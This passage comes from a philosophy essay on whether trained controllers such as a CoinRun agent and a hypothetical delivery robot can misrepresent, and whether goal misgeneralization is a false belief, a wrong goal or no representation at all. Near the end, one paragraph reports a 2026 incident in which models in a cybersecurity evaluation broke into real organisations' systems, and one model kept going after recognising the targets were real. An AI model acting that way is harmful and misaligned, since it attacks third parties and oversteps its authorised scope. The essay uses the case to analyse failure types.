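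Shea's example also provides less support than it first seems to. He argues that the animal's state represents number because number explains its choices across many different collections, whereas alternatives such as total surface area correlate with its state only somewhat. Experimenters can distinguish number from these alternatives by varying the collections, but in CoinRun's training levels the coin was always by the wall.

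We could therefore say that the target explains why the response exists, while the proxy describes the only response that training could have strengthened. The state should count as representing the target if its content depends on what the response was good for, and the proxy if its content depends on what the network can tell apart. Both readings predict the same behaviour on the test levels, so we can't use a cue-conflict test to decide between them.

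The critic in the same agent is a somewhat clearer case. Its training compared its output with the reward that followed, so on Millikan's and Shea's theories the natural reading of a high output is "much reward will follow". This was false at the end of a level without a coin, and we can say so without choosing between coins and walls. Neander's theory still counts against this reading, since the critic responded to the end of the level and not to future rewards.

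### What a few separating frames would change

Suppose now that the company's training set includes the 20 frames with a cone and no pedestrian, and that their labels say "don't brake". In the simple training formula, pedestrian frames push the weight w, which links orange to braking, up in proportion to 1 − w, and cone frames push it down in proportion to w. Training settles where the two balance:

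1,000 × (1 − w) = 20 × w, so w = 1,000/1,020 ≈ 0.98.

The robot still brakes for everything orange, but its training was different. If we removed the pedestrian frames from this training, the link between orange and braking would fall to 0, and if we removed the cone frames, it would rise to 1. The pedestrians therefore sustained the link despite the cones, which wasn't true of the original training. This gives Millikan and Shea a much better reason to say that the state represents "pedestrian ahead". It also counts against "obstacle ahead", because training penalised braking for an obstacle that wasn't a pedestrian.

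Shea offers a test for such cases, which he describes as evidence and not as a definition. We ask which correlation would most improve the system's performance if strengthened and most harm it if weakened. With the cones included, the robot is right on 10,000 of its 10,020 frames. If the unit stopped firing at the 20 cones, the robot would be right on all 10,020. If it stopped firing at 20 of the pedestrians instead, the robot would be right on only 9,980. The unit's correlation with orange would fall by the same amount in both cases, but performance would rise in the first and fall in the second, so performance depends on the correlation with pedestrians. We couldn't have made this comparison with the original frames, because every orange thing in them was on a pedestrian.

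The same 20 frames are a bigger problem for Dretske's account, which requires perfect indication, because the unit's firing no longer guarantees that a pedestrian is present. Millikan's account requires only that the signal matched the condition often enough to be useful.

On Neander's theory, the new frames don't change what the unit represents, because it still responds only to orange. They would if they changed what the unit responds to. Given enough frames of cones and of pedestrians dressed in grey, a network that could detect human outlines would learn to rely on those, and the unit would come to represent something like "human shape ahead". This is closer to the target, though it would also apply to a shop dummy.

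The labels on the new frames also matter. If the company wants its robots to stop at cones because cones mark trenches, it will label the 20 frames "brake". "Pedestrian ahead" then fails to explain some of the successes, while "hazard ahead" explains all of them. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, the unit will be right about the next cone it meets. Yet w would now be 1 instead of 0.98, and a robot that braked at any value above one half would behave the same with either value. It would be strange if one mislabelled frame could change a state's content, but none of these theories gives a minimum number of frames.

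### Pixels, objects and simulator variables

Theories that appeal to functions also face the distality problem, since they have to explain why the unit represents the vest or its wearer and not the orange patch on the camera's sensor. The same problem arises in the brain. Baker and colleagues mention cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. If representing something only means carrying information about it, such a cell simultaneously represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a piece of texture.

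Millikan's theory implies that the frog's signal represents food, not a pattern of light. The tongue mechanism needs the signal to correspond to food, because light doesn't feed frogs. Likewise, a braking controller's state doesn't represent a patch on the sensor, because the patch itself doesn't require braking. Artiga agrees that a theory like Millikan's can settle whether a state represents the proxy or the target, though he thinks it can't settle which of the target's properties the state represents. On Shea's account, the state doesn't represent the patch because the patch helps to explain success only through its correlation with something further away.

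Neander's theory needs an extra condition because the frog's visual system responds both to light and to the object that reflects it. Her condition is that the system was selected for responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. This makes the object the content. Responding to orange was not a means of responding to pedestrians in this sense. An orange surface causes the patch on the sensor, but being a pedestrian doesn't cause anything to be orange, so the unit never responded to pedestrians as such.

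So Neander's theory doesn't always favour the proxy. In Pong, the ball's height causes the height of the opponent's paddle. If training strengthened the agent's response to the paddle because responding to the paddle was a way of responding to the ball, then the agent's state can mean "the ball is high" and can be false when the opponent stands still. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin doesn't cause the wall. They only occur together. Shea imagines a frog whose signal responds to patches of light on the ground where prey tends to land a moment later. On his theory the signal represents the prey, even though the prey never causes it, whereas on Neander's it would represent the light.

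Simulators raise the problem in a new form. A coin in CoinRun is a few coloured pixels on the screen and an entry in the program's memory, and the reward depends on the entry. This hardly matters in a game, where a coin is nothing more than that. But suppose a company trains a robot entirely in simulation, with a reward that depends on the positions of simulated pedestrians. If the unit that triggers braking means "simulated pedestrian ahead", then every firing on a real street is false, even when a real person is ahead. One could give the unit a broader content, such as "person-shaped thing in the path", which covers both simulated and real pedestrians. Or one could base the unit's function on how people use the robot rather than on its training.

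Stored frames with labels cause a similar difficulty for Shea's theory. If we take the outcome that training stabilised to be agreement with the labels, the unit's correlation with the label "brake" is enough to explain it. The unit's correlation with pedestrians explains it only if we add that the labellers marked the frames with pedestrians. The unit's content would therefore be something like "this frame has the label 'brake'", but streets don't have labels. Shea notes that a designer's intentions can also make contents more definite. For the delivery robot this gives "pedestrian ahead", but the content would then depend largely on the company's purposes, when we hoped that training would determine it.

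### Errors that are always the same

If the theories that favour the target are right, a controller could be wrong every time it uses a certain state. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, says that reliable misrepresentation occurs when a state represents some property, every attribution of the property by means of that state is false, and these attributions regularly occur in the same kind of situation. Her earlier definition required only that most or all of the attributions be false, and Marc Artiga pointed out that a danger signal with many false alarms might then qualify. Under the 2016 definition, neither that signal nor the braking unit qualifies if it is sometimes right.

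On a street where all the pedestrians wear grey and only cones are orange, however, the unit would qualify on Millikan's theory, because it would still mean "pedestrian ahead" and all its firings would be false. Mendelovici allows that such theories can accommodate cases like this, in which the environment has changed since the state acquired its content, but she argues that the error tends to be unstable. A state that reliably occurs when something is present is likely to be useful, so natural selection starts to favour the new correspondence, and in later generations the state represents what is actually there.

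A frozen controller isn't under this pressure, so it will keep making the same error as long as nobody retrains it. If the company retrains it, the result depends on the feedback. The content may shift towards cones or hazards if training rewards stopping at cones, as Mendelovici would expect. But if training penalises stopping at cones, it will weaken that response, and the error will disappear without any change of content.

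Mendelovici's main objection is that a theory of content shouldn't rule out in advance what she calls clean cases, in which an error is useful, stable across generations and robustly caused. Her colour example would be such a case, because seeing tomatoes as red helps us find them even if nothing is really coloured. On Millikan's theory such an error is impossible, because the experience would represent whatever property of tomatoes made the response useful. According to Mendelovici, Artiga replied in 2013 that teleosemantics does rule out clean cases, but that this is not a problem for it.

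For a similar case with the robot, suppose the company filmed only shop dummies in orange vests and labelled every frame with a dummy "brake". The engineers may want to say that the unit means "person ahead" and has been wrong since its first training frame. None of the theories in the table allows this if the content comes from training alone, because the training included no people. Here Artiga's position seems reasonable. Mendelovici's colour example is persuasive because we know what it is like for a tomato to look red, so we have some idea of what the experience represents before we choose a theory. The only reason to think the braking unit was ever about people is that the company wanted it to be.

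## Must the controller be able to detect its own error?

On the theories that favour the target, the robot's stop at the cone is an error because of something the robot cannot access, such as the labels on old training frames. The robot does not detect the mistake, and it will stop for the next cone in the same way. Some philosophers think this is the wrong standard of correctness. They argue that if the robot itself represents the street, it must be able to find out, at least sometimes, that it was wrong.

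### Bickhard: error that the system can detect

In *Interaction and Representation*, the philosopher Mark Bickhard requires any theory of content to account for error that the system itself can detect. He argues that a state can be right for a system only if it could also be wrong for that system. If only an observer can tell whether the state is right or wrong, it represents something for the observer but not for the system.

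He thinks the standard theories fail this requirement. A frog knows nothing about the evolutionary history of its fly signal, so it can't compare that history with the pebble that just triggered it. Fodor's asymmetric dependence has the same problem, because only someone who can already tell horses from cows could work out which link depends on which. To check its signal in either way, the frog would need another way of knowing what was in front of it, but the signal was supposed to provide that knowledge.

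Bickhard also thinks that Fodor's test finds errors where there is no representation. A poison can activate a receptor on a cell because it resembles one of the body's chemical messengers. The poison's ability to do this depends on the messenger's ability, and not the reverse, so the case meets Fodor's test for error. But we can explain the poisoning without supposing that the cell mistook the poison for the messenger.

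Another reason for the requirement is that a system can't correct an error it can't detect. Bielecka and Miłkowski similarly argue in *Representationalism and Rationality* that misrepresentation is necessary for learning from mistakes. The braking controller improved during training, but a separate program compared its outputs with the labels and adjusted its weights. We could count the program and the network as one system that detected its own errors. But the company shipped only the network, so that combined system no longer exists when the robot meets the cone.

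Bickhard has to explain how a system could notice an error without first representing what happened, since otherwise his theory would assume what it sets out to explain. He considers a frog that sees a fly and the shadow of a hawk. To choose between flicking its tongue and jumping into the water, the frog needs some indication of what each action would lead to. Bickhard proposes that the indicated outcome is one of the frog's own internal states. A system can point to its own states without representing them, as a program can point to a subroutine. If the frog acts and doesn't enter the indicated state, the indication was false, and this failure can influence what the frog does next. On this account, the content is whatever the environment has to be like for the action to lead to that state. The frog's choice of action presupposes this condition implicitly.

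In a later paper, *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard discusses Millikan's example of an accidental exact copy of a lion, a case like Swampman. Since the copy works exactly as the original does, he concludes that functions that come only from history make no difference to what an animal does. The two identical CoinRun networks trained on different reward rules raise the same difficulty. Someone who thinks function depends on history could reply that a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even though every shop would accept it. That seems right, but it also illustrates Bickhard's complaint, because nobody could discover the forgery by examining the note.

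Bickhard's account of function is harder to apply to controllers. He holds that a part serves a function by helping to maintain a process that would otherwise stop, as a candle flame's heat does by melting the wax that feeds the flame. But a controller's weights stay on a disk whether or not the controller does anything useful. His requirement that a system be able to detect its own error doesn't depend on this account, so we can still apply it to controllers.

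### Buckner: content as the destination of learning

Buckner requires the system to detect its error and also to be disposed to revise its state so that the error becomes less likely. On his forward-looking theory, a state's content in a given environment is the property that the state would probably come to indicate better if error-correction learning revised it.

When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she said "Look at the big kitty!" On Buckner's theory, her concept already meant "cat", because she would probably come to apply it to cats and not tigers once she learned of her mistake. She could make an error because she had not yet learned to apply it that way. A theory based on her past responses might have to say instead that her concept covered both animals, since she had never been able to distinguish them.

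Buckner argues that the child can notice that her concept falls short without already knowing what it will become, so the account isn't circular. In Buckner's example, a plastic decoy sets off someone's "duck" state. Because of earlier experience, this state leads the person to expect quacking and feathers. When neither appears, the mismatch shows that something was wrong, and the person may give more weight to quacking in future. The comparison uses only present expectations and perceptions, which have simpler contents of their own. Buckner also denies that every revision is an improvement. A bad one causes further prediction errors and so tends not to last.

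The theory can guide experiments. Ravens guard their hidden food more carefully when a rival is watching, but for years researchers disagreed about whether the ravens represent the rival as seeing them or just respond to the direction of its gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner trained ravens to look through a peephole to steal food. The ravens later hid their own food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as if they were being watched, although no other bird was in view. Buckner takes this as evidence that they represented seeing all along, because they could adopt a new cue for it, but some sceptics remain unconvinced.

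The deployed braking unit can't adopt new cues, because its weights are frozen. Its original training doesn't qualify either, since Buckner excludes learning from labels. Someone had to know what was in each frame to label it, and this knowledge is what a theory of content is supposed to explain. Buckner also treats simple reinforcement learning as a source of a more basic kind of content, and he is concerned with the contents of whole organisms, not their parts. Applying the theory to the critic in a game-playing agent therefore goes beyond his claims. But the critic is a useful test case because it makes predictions and uses their errors to improve.

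### What a critic's error corrects

Engineers often train critics by temporal-difference learning, in which the critic's estimate at one moment is checked against what happens at the next. The error is

δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward just received, V is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. When an episode ends, V(next) is 0.

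Suppose γ is 0.99 and a critic trained on CoinRun estimates a value of 9.9 at the end wall. On a training level, the agent touches the coin there, receives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so the error is 10 + 0 − 9.9 = 0.1. On a test level with the coin somewhere else, the agent is still at the wall when time runs out and receives nothing, so the error is 0 + 0 − 9.9 = −9.9. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward received, the estimate falls to 8.91 after one such episode and below 5 after seven.

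Until time runs out, the critic's error signal stays small. While the agent jumps against the wall, each step brings no reward and another estimate of 9.9, so the error is 0 + 0.99 × 9.9 − 9.9 = −0.099. This calculation mostly compares one of the critic's estimates with the next, which is equally mistaken. The end of the episode provides a better check because it doesn't rely on the critic's estimate of what comes next.

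The table shows why the error of −9.9 does not mean that the agent has discovered there is no coin.

| What happens at the wall | Is "coin here" true? | Critic's error |
|---|---|---|
| The coin is there and pays 10 | Yes | 0.1 |
| The coin is elsewhere and nothing pays | No | −9.9 |
| The coin is there, but the designers have switched off its reward | Yes | −9.9 |
| The coin is elsewhere, but a bug pays 10 at the wall | No | 0.1 |

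The error depends only on the reward, so it directly measures the critic's mistakes about reward, not its mistakes about coins. If a learning agent played a version of the game with coins but no rewards, the critic would lower its estimate each time the agent picked up a coin. Its estimates of reward would become more accurate, even though the coin was there every time.

Buckner's theory could still connect the critic's high estimate with coins, because the property that matters on this theory is the one the estimate would come to indicate better with further learning. That property depends on which levels the agent plays next. If the coins are in random places and still give reward, learning would probably make the estimate indicate coins better. If there are no coins, the high estimate fades. More levels of the original kind would give the agent no way to separate the coin from the wall.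 Buckner quotes William James, who doubted that we would distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold.

Moving the same network to new levels could therefore change what its estimate represents, even before the network learns anything there. Buckner builds this dependence on the environment into his definition. This dependence causes little trouble for animals that spend their lives in one habitat, but an engineer can move a controller to a different environment in seconds.

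### Learning, frozen and self-checking controllers

Engineers often discard the critic after training and freeze the actor's weights, because the actor can choose moves without a critic. Such an agent makes no estimate at the wall and registers no error when time runs out. It is like the frog in a passage from Fodor that Buckner quotes. Fodor observes that people sometimes swat at things that only look like flies, but that frogs are prepared to go on snapping at pellets forever.

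A critic with frozen weights is an intermediate case. It would still compute an error of −9.9, but nothing would change as a result. Buckner would deny that this is enough, because the system isn't disposed to revise anything. Bickhard requires that a failure be able to influence later processing, so his verdict would depend on whether some other part of the controller could use the number.

A controller can also correct itself while its weights stay frozen. Suppose a more advanced delivery robot contains a model that predicts what its camera will show next. When the braking unit fires, the model predicts that the thing ahead will move within ten seconds. The cone stays still, so the robot cancels the alarm and drives around it. A language-model agent does something similar if it runs a command that should create a file, finds no file and tries a different command. Both cases seem to meet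 Bickhard's requirement, because the system changed what it did when an expected outcome failed to occur. But the robot will brake for the next cone, predict that it will move and have to correct itself again. On Buckner's theory, this isn't enough unless something from the episode carries over and makes the error less likely next time.

| Controller | What it can detect | What changes as a result | Can it be wrong by its own standard? |
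|---|---|---|---|
| Still learning, with its critic | A wrong prediction of reward | Its later estimates and actions | Yes, about reward |
| Frozen, with the critic discarded | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Frozen, with a predictive model it checks | A wrong prediction about the next few seconds | Its actions in that episode | Yes for Bickhard, but probably not for Buckner |

Even the learning agent compares only the critic's output with the reward. The actor changes in response, but the comparison doesn't test anything the actor's states may represent about the level. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment with the permeable wall, the actor and the critic responded to different features, so an error in the critic needn't correspond to a false state in the actor.

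Planned retraining doesn't obviously make a frozen controller able to misrepresent. Suppose the company intends to retrain the robot next month, using frames that teach it to ignore cones. One reader of the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* proposed that a state's function might depend on the selection it will face in the future, which would make today's stop at the cone an error. But on that view, if the company went bankrupt and cancelled the retraining, today's stop would not have been an error. Buckner can avoid this result because he counts only the system's own capacity to learn.

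### Mistakes as bad predictions

Another reader of the same dialogue proposed a simpler standard. When a cow at night sets off someone's horse neuron, the firing is mistaken if and only if it causes the person to make bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. Someone who confidently expects a horse is wrong if the light shows a cow. But if the person expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the neuron may have meant "horse or cow at night", in which case it was accurate.

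This lets us choose between a narrow content and a disjunctive one without looking at the system's history. In the more advanced robot, a confident prediction that the thing ahead will move supports "pedestrian ahead" over "pedestrian or orange cone ahead", since cones don't tend to move. The original braking unit only triggers braking and doesn't lead to any predictions, so by this standard its firing at the cone is not a mistake, although the stop may still be a bad outcome.

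The proposal is less strict than Bickhard's requirement, because a prediction can be bad even if nobody ever switches on the flashlight. It still needs some refinement, because someone can correctly identify a horse and wrongly predict that it will eat a carrot, if the horse isn't hungry. Similarly, if a robot correctly gives a 98% chance that the thing ahead will move, the thing will still fail to move about once in fifty times, so a single failure doesn't show that the robot misidentified anything.

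The proposal also risks circularity, because it explains the content of the horse neuron by relying on a prediction that already has content, such as an expectation of brown fur. Bickhard responds by making the expected outcome an internal state that the system needn't represent, while Buckner allows the predicted features to have simpler contents that come from evolution or basic learning. An engineer could use either answer for a controller, but Buckner's would still need a separate theory of the simpler contents.

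### Errors that nobody notices

Animals often seem to misperceive things without finding out, so a theory of representation that requires error detection may exclude too much. *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, a paper in *Mind & Language*, argues that the requirement is unmotivated and too strong, and that theories with it can't account for the representations scientists propose to explain visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we have measured them. A natural explanation is that the visual system misrepresents their lengths, whether or not it can detect the error.

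A defender could reply that the person with the ruler has detected the error, and that the person is the system that matters. This reply is less convincing for a simple animal without a ruler. Bickhard could say that even a frog may detect a failure if swallowing a pellet doesn't lead to the internal state that normally follows a meal. He asks only that error be detectable in principle, so a representation may often be false without the frog noticing.

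Buckner makes a larger concession, which is that there are several kinds of content and his theory describes only one. A frog that never learns to ignore pellets lacks this kind, but its signal may have a more basic content from natural selection. If we treat the frozen robot the same way, its braking unit lacks forward-looking content but could still misrepresent a cone by the standard of its training. This seems sensible. The ability to detect errors greatly affects how a controller behaves after a mistake, but it doesn't follow that a controller without this ability can't make mistakes.

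*Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* combines the two approaches by defending a teleosemantic theory in which a system detects errors by checking whether its representations are coherent with one another. If a system can do this, whether a representation is true can affect what happens inside the system. For example, a robot might detect a conflict when its camera indicates a pedestrian but its heat sensor indicates nothing warm. But coherent representations can still be false, and a robot whose sensors had all learned to respond to orange would detect no conflict at the cone.

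### Learning towards a better proxy

The most important objection for controllers is that learning may stop at a better proxy instead of reaching the target. Suppose the robot keeps learning to predict its next camera images. Cones stay still and most pedestrians don't, so the braking unit may gradually stop responding to cones, but it may come to respond to anything that moves by itself, including dogs. If learning would end there, then on Buckner's theory the unit's content was never "pedestrian ahead", and the unit will be correct when it fires in response to a dog.

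Buckner could answer that this depends on how much the robot predicts. He expects learning to settle on clusters of features that reliably occur together, which for many animals will be the natural kinds around them. People differ from dogs in gait, shape and sound. A robot that had to predict all of this would predict better if it treated them differently, whereas a critic that predicts a single number has much less information for telling them apart. This answer is plausible, but it works only if the differences between the target and the best remaining proxy affect something that the robot predicts.

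If they don't, Buckner accepts the consequence. He refuses to attribute content beyond what a system could learn to distinguish, even when given good evidence of its mistakes. The theory then gives the unit a definite content and allows it to be wrong about cones while it is still learning. But the company wanted a state that would also be wrong about dogs.

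## Is the failure a false description, a wrong goal, or no representation at all?

The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may wrongly take the coin to be at the right-hand end, where it always was in training, and run there to get it. Or it may make no mistake about the coin and be competently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, such as getting as far right as possible. It's also possible that the picture on the screen makes it move right even though nothing inside it represents a coin, a place or a goal.

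The definition of "goal misgeneralization" that Langosco and colleagues give doesn't settle whether the agent has a wrong goal, though the term suggests that it does. An agent that ran to the wall because it expected a coin there would also appear to pursue something other than the reward. When introducing the example, they suggest that the agent might not recognise the coin in its new place, which sounds more like a false description than a wrong goal.

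### Shopping lists and inventories

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that a shopper can use a grocery list as instructions for what to buy or as a record of what they bought. If the list includes butter but the bag contains none, the mistake is in what the shopper bought when the list is a set of instructions, and in the list when it is a record. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses this example to explain the difference between directive and descriptive content.

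On her account, a representation is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it in bringing about what it specifies, as a blueprint guides a builder. A descriptive representation has a truth condition, which must hold for the user's response to succeed in the normal way. For example, my belief that an umbrella is in the hall closet can help me stay dry in the normal way only if an umbrella is there.

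A state in the CoinRun agent is descriptive if it means "the coin is at the right-hand end", and it becomes false when the experimenters move the coin. If the state instead means "go to the right-hand end", it is directive, so it can't be false, and the agent carries it out.

### States that describe and direct at once

Millikan thinks the simplest representations are pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe the world and direct action. She named them after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces two ways. Her clearest example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it means "come here now and eat". But coming gets the chicks fed only if there is food there, so the call also means "here's food now".

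Millikan assumes that the call leads the chicks directly to walk over, without their first forming a belief about where the food is and combining it with a desire to eat. She argues that such signals are therefore more primitive than beliefs or desires. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure directive only by combining it with some facts. An animal that has either must therefore already be capable of simple practical reasoning, which chicks don't need in order to follow a call.

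The same analysis applies to a state that makes the CoinRun agent run to the right, if training strengthened the state's effect because the coin was on the right. The state would mean roughly "coin that way, go that way". Once the coin has moved, the description is false, although the agent still follows the directive. The delivery robot's braking unit would likewise mean "pedestrian ahead, brake", and its description is false at the cone even though the robot brakes. We therefore don't always have to choose between a false description and a successful directive, because one state can have both.

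This doesn't fully settle whether the agent had the wrong goal. Training reinforced running right, but it also reinforced getting the coin, so the directive could be "go that way" or "get the coin". If it is "get the coin", the agent has the goal its designers wanted and fails to achieve it because the description is false. The same question arises for Millikan's hen, whose call could be read as directing the chicks to come, to eat or to be nourished.

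Philosophers also dispute whether pushmi-pullyu states fit the rest of Millikan's theory. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that adding them to the core claims of teleosemantics implies that all representations are pushmi-pullyu. My belief about the umbrella would then be partly an instruction, and the contrast with simpler states would disappear. One possible response is that the reasons for recognising pushmi-pullyu states don't depend on any particular theory of content, so the conflict would count against teleosemantics rather than against these states.

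Some philosophers instead look at how rigidly a system responds. They model representations as signals in a game where a sender observes the world and a receiver acts on the sender's signals. A signal is directive if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and descriptive if the response varies with the situation. Since the robot brakes every time the unit fires, this approach favours reading the signal as the instruction "brake now", which can't be false. Millikan would say that the unit also describes the street, so the two approaches disagree about whether the stop at the cone involves a false representation.

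### Why a simple controller may leave nothing to decide

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent can either run on to the end of the level or turn aside to a yellow object nearby. Let q be the probability, in the agent's view, that the coin is at the end and not nearby. Let c be the value it places on getting a coin, and g the value it places on reaching the end for its own sake. Then

value of running on = q × c + g,

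value of turning aside = (1 − q) × c.

Very different agents can arrive at the same two values.

| Agent | q | c | g | Value of running on | Value of turning aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a false description | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Has a wrong goal | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Has some of both | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0 |

All three agents run past the coin, and they would do so equally often even if their choices were somewhat random. Langosco and colleagues mention a related problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Several rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. The goal is even harder to identify if we also don't know what the agent takes the world to be like.

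There is still a fact about what went wrong in these three agents, because each has its own values for q, c and g. A simple controller may not have these separate quantities. In the simplified delivery robot, a single weight w connects orange to braking. We could describe w = 1 as the belief that orange things are pedestrians or as the goal of stopping for orange things, and nothing else in the controller makes either description more accurate.

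The CoinRun network is much larger, so we can't assume that it is this simple. But Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which compute each move from the current input and keep nothing from earlier moments. Such an agent can't notice a coin, remember where it was and plan a route back to it. Its behaviour may depend on an assumption that nothing in the network represents, namely that the coin is at the end. Running right was a good policy only because the coin was there.

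Some people would reply that an agent has a goal if it behaves as though it did. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea calls such approaches to AI agency instrumentalist and contrasts them with approaches that require real internal representations. Instrumentalists can easily say that the CoinRun agent has a goal, but their approach, like the earlier test for agents and devices, can't distinguish a wrong goal from a false description.

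### What would separate them in a richer controller

Suppose an agent has a map of the level, a list of how much it values different things, and a planner that uses both to choose a route. The map determines q, and the list contains c and g. We could then distinguish a false description from a wrong goal by changing the agent's evidence, values or task.

| Change | Agent that wrongly expects the coin at the end | Agent that values reaching the end |
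|---|---|---|
| It gets convincing evidence that the coin is behind it | Turns back | Runs on |
| Its designers make coins harmful and update only its list of values | Avoids the end | Runs on |
| They ask it to point to the coin | Points to the end | Points to the coin |

Changing c to −10 in the formula gives the second row. For the agent with the false description, running on is now worth −10 and turning aside is worth 0, so it stays away from the end. For the agent with the wrong goal, running on is still worth 10.

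In one CoinRun test level, the agent kept jumping against the wall with the coin in plain view behind it. This counts somewhat against the idea that it had a belief about the coin's location and updated that belief on evidence. But the agent may not have recognised the coin anywhere except beside a wall, in which case the image gave it no evidence it could use. A fair test needs to use evidence that affects the controller in other situations.

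We can also ask whether the same state serves different goals. Millikan notes that a belief about where an umbrella is can help someone stay dry or work out whether a friend has returned it. If a state records where the coin is, a more capable agent should be able to use it to fetch the coin, avoid it or predict what the screen will show there. If the state only ever makes the agent run right, we have much less reason to call it a description.

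The test for goals is roughly the reverse. Ward (2026) argues in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Because the same intention can lead to any of these actions, it helps explain how the person would get the ingredient in different circumstances.

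Suppose a state in the CoinRun agent makes it run on flat ground, jump at a pit and wait for a monster to pass, all of which help it move further right. On Ward's account, this state could represent the goal of moving right. But if the state only makes the agent press the "right" key, while other parts of the network handle the jumping and waiting, it is just a trigger for that one action. We can't tell which is true from the whole agent's ability to get past obstacles.

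Ward also requires the state's contribution to be specific, which roughly means that small changes to the state produce small changes in the outcome. This rules out states that help with almost everything. Parts of the brain that maintain balance contribute to throwing a ball, but they don't represent the goal of throwing it. A part of the CoinRun network that keeps the agent out of pits might likewise help it reach the end without representing that goal.

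The most direct evidence would come from altering the agent's predictions and choices independently. If the agent expects a coin at the end, removing that expectation should change its route only if it values coins. Changing what it values should not change the expectation. If every change to one also changes the other, a single pushmi-pullyu state is the better explanation. There may be cases in between, since Danón's *Pushmi-pullyu Representations and Mindreading in Chimpanzees* distinguishes "pure" pushmi-pullyu states from more complex ones that let an animal respond more flexibly.

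The same approach could help with the robot controllers that picked up a Coke can when the instruction was to put a spoon on a towel. They may have misidentified the can as the spoon, or the scene may have triggered the grasp regardless of the instruction. An experimenter could keep the scene the same and change the instruction to pushing the spoon away. If the controllers pushed the can away, they would be applying the instruction to the wrong object. If they picked up the can again, a direct link from the scene to the movement would be more plausible.

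An agent's written reasoning sometimes gives more evidence of which failure occurred. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes several models that were told they were in a simulated security exercise without internet access. Because of a misconfiguration they did have access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. In most of the runs, according to Anthropic, the models falsely believed that these systems were part of the exercise. One model considered that its actions might have real consequences but then dismissed the possibility, and another stopped once it concluded that its target was real. A third, older model recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. Accurate information is the remedy for a false belief about the target, and Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions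 about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented the problem, but a model that continues after recognising a real target needs training that changes what it does with that knowledge. The two failures can also overlap, because in two of its four runs the older model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which is another false belief. This is Anthropic's account of its own models, and it relies partly on their written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced them.

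### The case for no representation

Most of these tests assume that the controller contains something like a map, a belief or a goal. William Ramsey thinks we should first ask what a state does that makes it a representation. In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, he calls this the job description challenge. He distinguishes it from the question of what gives a representation its particular content, which informational and teleosemantic theories mostly try to answer.

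Ramsey mainly criticizes what he calls the receptor notion of representation. A receptor is a state that some condition in the environment reliably activates, and scientists often say that it represents that condition. Ramsey objects that many things respond reliably without representing anything. The immune system responds to infections, for instance, but we don't say its job is to represent them. If reliable activation were enough for representation, the claim that thinking involves representations would only mean that specific conditions trigger the states involved in thinking. Ward explains that Ramsey therefore regards receptors as causal mediators or relay switches.

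The braking unit seems to be a receptor in this sense, and it resembles the firing pin in Ramsey's rifle example. Calling it a directive doesn't obviously help, because Ward argues that a trigger, a state that reliably causes one specific behaviour, needn't represent a command. The heart's contractions move oxygen around the body, but they aren't instructions to the blood. Similarly, a nerve cell in the spine makes a muscle contract without representing the command "contract". Ward takes no side on whether receptors represent. But if Ramsey is right about receptors and Ward is right about triggers, the unit neither describes the street nor directs the robot, so even the pushmi-pullyu reading fails.

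This view also makes good predictions. If we know that the CoinRun agent moves right and avoids obstacles, we can predict that it will ignore the coin and keep going through a permeable wall. Adding that it "thinks" the coin is at the end doesn't improve either prediction, and may make the second one worse, since we might expect an agent looking for a coin beside the wall to stop there. Ward quotes, with some approval, the philosopher Tim van Gelder's general point that we have no reason to call a system representational if doing so explains nothing more.

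Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a more radical objection. They point out that one thing can vary reliably with another without having content that could be true or false. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, for example, but the rings have no such content. An animal can respond to natural signs like these, and evolution can explain why, without any of the animal's states having content. On their view, content comes later, with social practices such as language.

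Their objection is a serious problem for teleosemantics because they can accept most of what it says about functions. They can agree that the frog's response is for catching food and that it fails when the frog snaps at a pellet. But a heart also fails when it stops pumping, and nobody thinks that failure is a falsehood. So even if training gave the braking unit the function of responding to pedestrians, the theorist would still have to explain why responding to the cone misrepresents it, rather than just being a response to the wrong thing.

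Teleosemanticists can reply that some signals do more than set off a response. A honeybee's dance varies with the location of nectar, and other bees vary their flight to match. If a dance indicates a place with no nectar, we can say which place it indicated and how far that was from the nectar. This looks much more like a false statement than a heart attack does. The reply helps less with the braking unit, which only fires or doesn't fire. It would help more with a controller whose state varied with a pedestrian's position and adjusted the robot's steering to match.

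### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan holds that computational systems represent only the inputs and outputs of the mathematical function they compute. Facchin's *Troubles with mathematical contents* illustrates her view with the retina. In David Marr's theory of vision, the retina computes a function that smooths the pattern of light and makes sharp changes stand out. In our environment, sharp changes in light often occur at the edges of objects, so the function helps us see edges. We can say for convenience that the retina represents edges, but Egan considers this only a gloss on the scientific explanation.

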